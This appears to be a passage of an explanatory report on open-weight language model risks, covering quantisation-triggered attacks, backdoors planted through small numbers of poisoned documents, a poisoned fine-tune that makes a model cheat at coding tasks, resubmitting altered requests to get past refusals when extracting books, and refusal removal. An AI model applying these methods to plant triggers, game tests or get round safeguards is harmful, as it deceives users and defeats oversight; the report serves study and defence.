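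Merging combines two or more models by averaging their weights or mixing them in some other way. Merging two models that behave identically can produce one that behaves differently. For example, suppose two models each multiply their input by $u \times v$. One has $u=2$ and $v=0.5$, and the other has $u=0.5$ and $v=2$, so both multiply by 1. Averaging gives $u=v=1.25$, and the merged model multiplies by about 1.56. People usually merge descendants of the same base model, whose weights are closer together than this, but the merged model still needs its own tests. Casper and colleagues list merging and quantisation among the changes that researchers have found can impair a model's safety.

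Whoever runs the model also chooses the chat format, the system prompt and whether the model reasons before it answers. These choices can affect its behaviour as much as a change to the weights. For example, leaving out the system prompt made the edited Llama 2 models far more harmful, and testing the first TAR biosecurity model in its chat format revealed hazardous knowledge that had not shown up in the standard test format.

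Companies that host open-weight models choose the numerical precision and default instructions for their customers, who may see only the model's name. Two hosts can offer the same model with different settings, so a safety result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

Rare tokens can cause odd behaviour too. Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary before pre-training, sometimes using different text from the training data. A string that is common in that text but rare in the training data gets its own token, but the model has almost no chance to learn how to use it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that some early GPT models could not repeat when asked. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents automatic methods for finding such under-trained tokens. Ordinary safety tests seldom include them. People who modify a model can also create under-trained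 tokens if they add tokens for a new chat format and train on too few examples.

An attacker can use rounding to hide bad behaviour. Different sets of full-precision weights can round to the same quantised weights, so a well-behaved model and a malicious one can have the same quantised version. Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, showed that an attacker can use this to publish a model that looks safe at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantises it. That person may be an ordinary user trying to fit the model on a home computer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to nine types of GGUF, a popular file format for running models locally, and tested it on three models. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) continued work on the threat. Testing a full-precision model therefore doesn't show that its quantised version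 is safe.

### Planted behaviour

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Someone who modifies and republishes a model can add one through fine-tuning. An outsider can also try to plant one in the original model through data poisoning, which means getting malicious text into its training data.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they almost never contain the trigger. If a model passes all of 1,000 tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of similar prompts. That estimate doesn't apply to prompts containing a phrase that none of the tests included. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers, which is too many to test.

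Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. These documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger.

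They measured gibberish by perplexity, which for $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\Big)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

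In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect it. Larger training sets may therefore be easier to poison, because they draw on more sources and the attacker doesn't need to plant more documents.

Fine-tuning gave similar results with a more dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused requests without the trigger or with a similar phrase in its place, and its general abilities were about the same as those of a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

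The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a modern chatbot dangerous. It tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, partly because this could be measured without further training. More complicated behaviour may take more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a Pythia model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Earlier studies of whether backdoors survive safety training used smaller models or planted the backdoor after pre-training, so they don't settle the question.

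Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When given that instruction, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like the model before fine-tuning. When the researchers added clean examples with an ordinary instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% with the grading-script instruction but didn't change with an ordinary one.

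Their explanation is that the task and the unusual instruction always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can tie the cheating to the task. The clean examples have a similar task without the instruction or the cheating. Only the instruction distinguishes the two groups, so it becomes the trigger.

### What checks on a copy can show

A user can check whether a download is identical to the developer's file by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash. A match rules out tampering since release, but the original may already contain a backdoor, and an identical file can still misbehave after quantisation. Every fine-tuned or quantised copy has a different hash, so a mismatch isn't evidence of malice.

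Other methods can help trace where a modified copy came from. Developers can build a watermark into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that quantisation, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can make current watermarks for attributing content undetectable. Heritage inference compares two models' weights to estimate whether one descends from the other. Comparing a single pair takes fairly little computation, but mapping a whole site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods don't handle merged models with several parents. Identifying a copy's parent also doesn't show what the copy learned in later training.

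Proof of training uses cryptography to show that a developer followed a stated procedure, such as leaving out a certain kind of data. It currently requires too much computation for models with billions of weights and trillions of training examples. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods. Only the gpt-oss report described tests of deliberately modified versions.

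Similarly, if a scan for triggers finds a phrase that reliably sets off bad behaviour, the tester can confirm it by running the model, but if the scan finds nothing, there may be no trigger or the scan may have looked for the wrong kind. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the trigger was a subject, a fishing trip, that users can mention in many ordinary ways, so a search for odd strings of tokens would probably miss it.

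Wang and colleagues had more success looking inside the model. The toxic persona feature distinguished the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the others and sometimes revealed a problem before the test questions did. This method requires comparing the model with the version from before fine-tuning, and a feature that is inactive on the tester's prompts could still become active on others.

Checking a modified copy's training data can help if whoever made the copy publishes that data. But Clarke and colleagues found that a dataset that does almost nothing alone can create a backdoor once someone mixes it with clean examples, so approving each dataset separately isn't enough. The tester has to examine the whole mixture, then test the finished copy at the precision and in the format people will use.

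## Whether open weights add risk beyond closed models

People can remove an open-weight model's refusals cheaply, but that alone doesn't make publishing the weights more dangerous than selling access to them. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
2. Nobody can recall the copies or see what people do with them.
3. The models are capable enough to help with serious harm.
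4. People actually misuse them.

The first two claims are close to certain, and the last has the least evidence. Even if all four are true, the conclusion depends on what the same people could have done if the developer had kept the weights private.

### Closed models fail too

Few people dispute that users can remove the safeguards from open weights, but defenders of open release point out that closed models' safeguards also fail. Cisco's researchers got harmful answers from every closed model they tested in multi-turn conversations, and Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

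Closed models have improved since then, at least in cybersecurity. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in the result. But the nonprofit SaferAI similarly found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

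Some of this gap comes from Z.ai's choices rather than openness. Mistral Large 4 refuses most malicious cyber requests as released. When the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models on requests for help with terrorism, the two safest were Claude and the open-weight Falcon3. Openness matters more after release, because a provider can strengthen a closed model's defences after an attack, but a developer can't restore refusals in a copy that someone has edited.

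Closed models also leak training data. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT recovered thousands of short passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books. They gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and, if a model continued roughly correctly, kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers resubmitted altered versions of the request until one worked.

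The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book. The researchers counted only long, nearly word-for-word passages. The costs come from The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*.

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Altered requests needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | About $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
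| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | About $8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Extraction from GPT-4.1 cost little because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The table isn't a fair ranking, since the researchers used different settings for each model and don't claim to have extracted as much as possible from any of them. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. All four models failed at the first step on a novel published in July 2025, after their training, which is good evidence that they had memorized the text recovered from the other books.

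A closed model's provider can fix such a leak once it is discovered, but this is an advantage only if the provider does so. Ahmed and colleagues warned the four companies in September 2025. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, although Anthropic may simply have retired it. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day warning period ended.

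### Recall and monitoring

OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b as it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, so it had to look for serious problems before release. It did this by fine-tuning the model for dangerous uses.

The hardware needed to run the largest open-weight models restores some control over their use. A model with a trillion parameters won't run on a home computer, so most people who want one will rent it from a hosting company, which can watch for misuse and turn customers away. But an attacker needs only one host that doesn't, or enough money for a few data-centre chips. The protection also weakens over time. According to a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards catch up to the best AI performance within a year.

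Sites that distribute models can also remove them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose publisher had advertised it for offensive cyber use. The same publisher still offered other unrestricted models there in November. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily designed for either. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model can make it much harder to get.

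Monitoring is an advantage of closed models, but an imperfect one. People have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public. A clinic with patient records or a journalist with a confidential source also has a reason to choose an open-weight model, since no company would be reading what they enter.

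### How far open models lag behind

A model with no refusals isn't dangerous if it can't do much. For several years, the leading open-weight models have been only a short time behind the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

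The lag depends on when it is measured as well as on the model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow until someone releases a better open-weight model.

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on the test. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six on tests with public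 ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train on the questions, so general indexes may overstate the abilities of open-weight models.

A six-month lag offers little protection if the closed models of six months ago were already dangerous, and in cybersecurity they arguably were. The US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three newer simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network.

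Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix some time before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

One counterargument is that defenders get the better models first. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI likewise treats the lag as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed provider's protections. But the Firefox result shows that finding and fixing a flaw early doesn't help users who haven't yet received the fix.

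### Modified copies and actual misuse

Models without refusals are easy to find. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models when NPR checked in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July 2026, but that count also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", the name of a popular removal tool, so the difference from NPR's count doesn't measure growth.

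Neither figure measures harm. One edited model can appear many times, once for each file size, and some uploads probably have almost no users. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre suggested that police could use them to simulate attacks.

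Michigan Public's evidence of harmful use is anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a removal tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. These cases show that people with bad intentions know about such models, but not that anyone carried out a crime they couldn't otherwise have committed.

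Tech Against Terrorism's records are closer to proof of harm. By July 2026 it had counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The total doesn't show how many cases involved an open-weight model, or how many of the attacks would have gone ahead without AI.

The clearest case of widespread harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People changed published weights for a purpose the developers had tried to prevent, and nobody could take the weights back. Critics of open release fear the same will happen with language models. It won't necessarily, because an abusive image is harmful in itself, while someone given instructions for an attack must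 still carry it out.

It is well established that people can get open-weight language models that can produce harmful content, but mostly not established that these models add harm beyond closed models. This is partly because nobody can monitor how people use a model on their own computers, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the added harm is small.

### Marginal risk

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to organise this dispute in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that the risk of an open release should count only to the extent that it exceeds the risk from closed models and existing technology such as search engines. In symbols, the marginal risk is

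$$\Delta = H_{\text{release}} - H_{\text{no release}}$$

where $H$ is the expected harm in each case. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of fraud, and 50 would succeed with search engines, older open-weight models and jailbroken closed ones. If a new release raises the number to 55, its marginal harm is 5 frauds, even if all 55 fraudsters used the new model.

Their framework has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk and the existing defences, and looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that the open model adds. The analyst then asks how easily society could defend against the marginal risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When they applied the framework to published studies of misuse, they found that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

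Much of the research on jailbreaks and fine-tuning can't show whether open weights add risk beyond closed models. StrongREJECT's questions are easy to answer with a web search, so a model could answer them all fully and still add almost no risk. Tech Against Terrorism made a more relevant comparison, grading the difference between models' answers and what software found by searching the web for the same information. For weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results. However, a model needed only one such answer to be counted, and four of the models were closed, so the test measures what AI adds to a search engine rather than what open weights add to closed models.

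The test can also understate risk when models improve in small steps. If the baseline includes every earlier open-weight release, each new one may add very little. Twenty releases that each add 5 frauds add 100 in total, although each looked harmless compared with the last. A developer can fairly say that its release changed little, but a government deciding whether to allow such releases in general should use a world without them as the baseline.

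Open weights probably add little risk when the harmful information is easy to find online or available from older models. They add more when a skill is rare and closed providers have managed to restrict access to it. Advanced hacking now seems to be such a skill, since the best open-weight models are only months behind closed models whose safeguards held up in Anthropic's tests. The same skill also helps defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, so a full estimate of the added risk would subtract the attacks it helps them prevent.

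### Benefits of openness

Outside researchers needed access to weights to find the refusal direction, measure how much text Llama 3.1 had memorised from a novel, and test tamper resistance. Developers of closed models can do such research on their own models, but others have to trust the results they report.

Local use matters most where there is no reliable connection or no commercial market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and chose favourable examples. The models are also small or specialised, so the examples support openness in general much more strongly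 than they support publishing the weights of the most capable models.

The argument about power does apply to the most capable models. If a handful of companies control the best AI, they also decide what everyone else may use it for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the removal tool mentioned above, told NPR that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in the existing power structure. Even if he is right, giving everyone a model that can break into computers may not be the right remedy.

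Casper and colleagues recommend studying staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and published the weights a few weeks later, in November. Even a trial that short gives outsiders time to test a model while its developer can still change it.

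### What governments have decided

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the marginal-risk approach in a July 2024 report. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the release of weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence, keep evaluating it and be ready to act, possibly with restrictions, if the risks grew. The report concerned models far weaker than today's.

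American debate has since shifted to where models come from. In the summer of 2026, Washington considered a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In November, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two House committees had called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They recommended keeping those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to compete with them. The chairs object more to dependence on China than to open weights, so their objection would not apply to an American model whose refusals anyone can remove.

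The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and those duties depend on the model's capability and licence. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and business customers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to have. Developers of these models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

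Some open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use by the size of the user base or require separate commercial agreements, so Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Directional ablation uses a tiny fraction of that, so a person who removes a model's refusals and republishes it normally wouldn't take on those duties.
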